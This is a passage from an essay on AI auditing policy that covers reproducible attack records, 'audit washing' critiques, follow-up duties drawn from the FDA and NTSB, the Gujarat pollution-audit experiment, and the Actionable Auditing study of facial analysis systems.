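Reproducible attacks are especially useful for checking whether a problem has been fixed. If the record contains only a summary, such as "the assistant sometimes gives unsafe advice", nobody can test a company's claim to have fixed the problem. With the original messages, the version number and the settings, an engineer or an outside auditor can run the same attack again. They should also try variations, because a narrow patch may stop the original attack but not similar ones.

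Four people cannot represent the industry, and three of the researchers work for eBay, which sells through such systems. The study also ended before anyone had to repair a product, so it shows what practitioners say they need but not what makes them act. Its suggestions take so little effort that they can be adopted without stronger evidence, because an auditor who has carried out an attack already has most of the details.

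### Audit washing

Some critics doubt that better records would help much. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing had spread through British public life partly as a ritual that reassured people. Auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work those systems are supposed to control. Organisations then reshape themselves to be easy to audit, and may put more effort into their records than into the work itself.

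Larkfield could easily write a policy on bias testing, make an employee responsible for it, hold quarterly meetings and keep signed minutes. An auditor who checked only that these things existed would find no fault, even though the tool was still rejecting qualified women.

In 2022, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied a similar criticism to AI, using the term "audit washing" to describe how a weak audit can make a harmful system look acceptable. The New York audits include some examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result in green. Gerchick and colleagues also mention "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries several datasets or models and presents the one with the best figures.

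The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It says the New York law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits that check only whether a document exists. It applies less to control tests that compare the hash of the tested model with that of the deployed one, or recalculate selection rates from the original applications, because a company can't pass them by improving its minutes. These tests also depend on records, so part of the remedy for empty paperwork is to keep records that an auditor can compare with what the system did.

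### Follow-up, penalties and the missing experiment

Defenders of auditing can reply that other fields have made auditing work by attaching consequences to its findings. FDA inspectors list the faults they find at a factory on a form. The firm must reply within 15 working days if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. Inspectors may also return. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for refusing any.

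A duty to reply would remove much of the ambiguity in both New York and the Belfer Center report. If every employer in the city had to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it did not need one, an employer that filed neither would be in violation. A similar rule could require a frontier developer to tell an evaluator within 90 days whether it had fixed a fault, planned to fix it or disputed it. The reply could be confidential where the details would help attackers. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

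A small case from outside AI shows these steps in order. The New York City Comptroller, a different official from the state comptroller, audited a business association on 47th Street. The Comptroller later followed up and found that the association had not carried out all the recommendations and that new problems had appeared. The Comptroller called on the city to withhold the association's funds. The association then signed its first contract with the city since 2019. The threat to its funding may have been the reason, but one case is not enough to establish that.

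The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just within the legal limit when they were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which the researchers chose the auditor at random, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

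The experiment changed the auditors' incentives and added checks on their work, but it did not vary how much documentation the factories kept. It is therefore stronger evidence for independent payment and follow-up than for record-keeping. Pollution is also easier to measure than most harms from AI.

The nearest equivalent in AI is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the facial analysis audit that had found high error rates for darker-skinned women in three companies' systems. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

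That comparison suggests that publicly naming a company can lead it to fix its product, though the auditors did not choose the companies at random, and Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results to compare. It also complicates the case for system records, because the auditors used none. They needed only photographs, access to the products and a careful record of their own method, which let them repeat the test.

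No comparable study has isolated the effect of a developer's documentation on harm from its AI systems. Researchers cannot use the New York law for this, because nobody collected impact ratios across employers before it took effect and nobody knows which employers it covers now. A city that buys AI tools could run a better test. It could require full records from a randomly chosen half of its suppliers, send auditors to all of them, and have a separate team measure error rates at the start and a year later. If it also chose at random which suppliers got a follow-up visit, it could learn whether the records, the visits or only the two together led to repairs. The measurements would have to come from the city's own tests, because suppliers that keep better records will also have more recorded faults.
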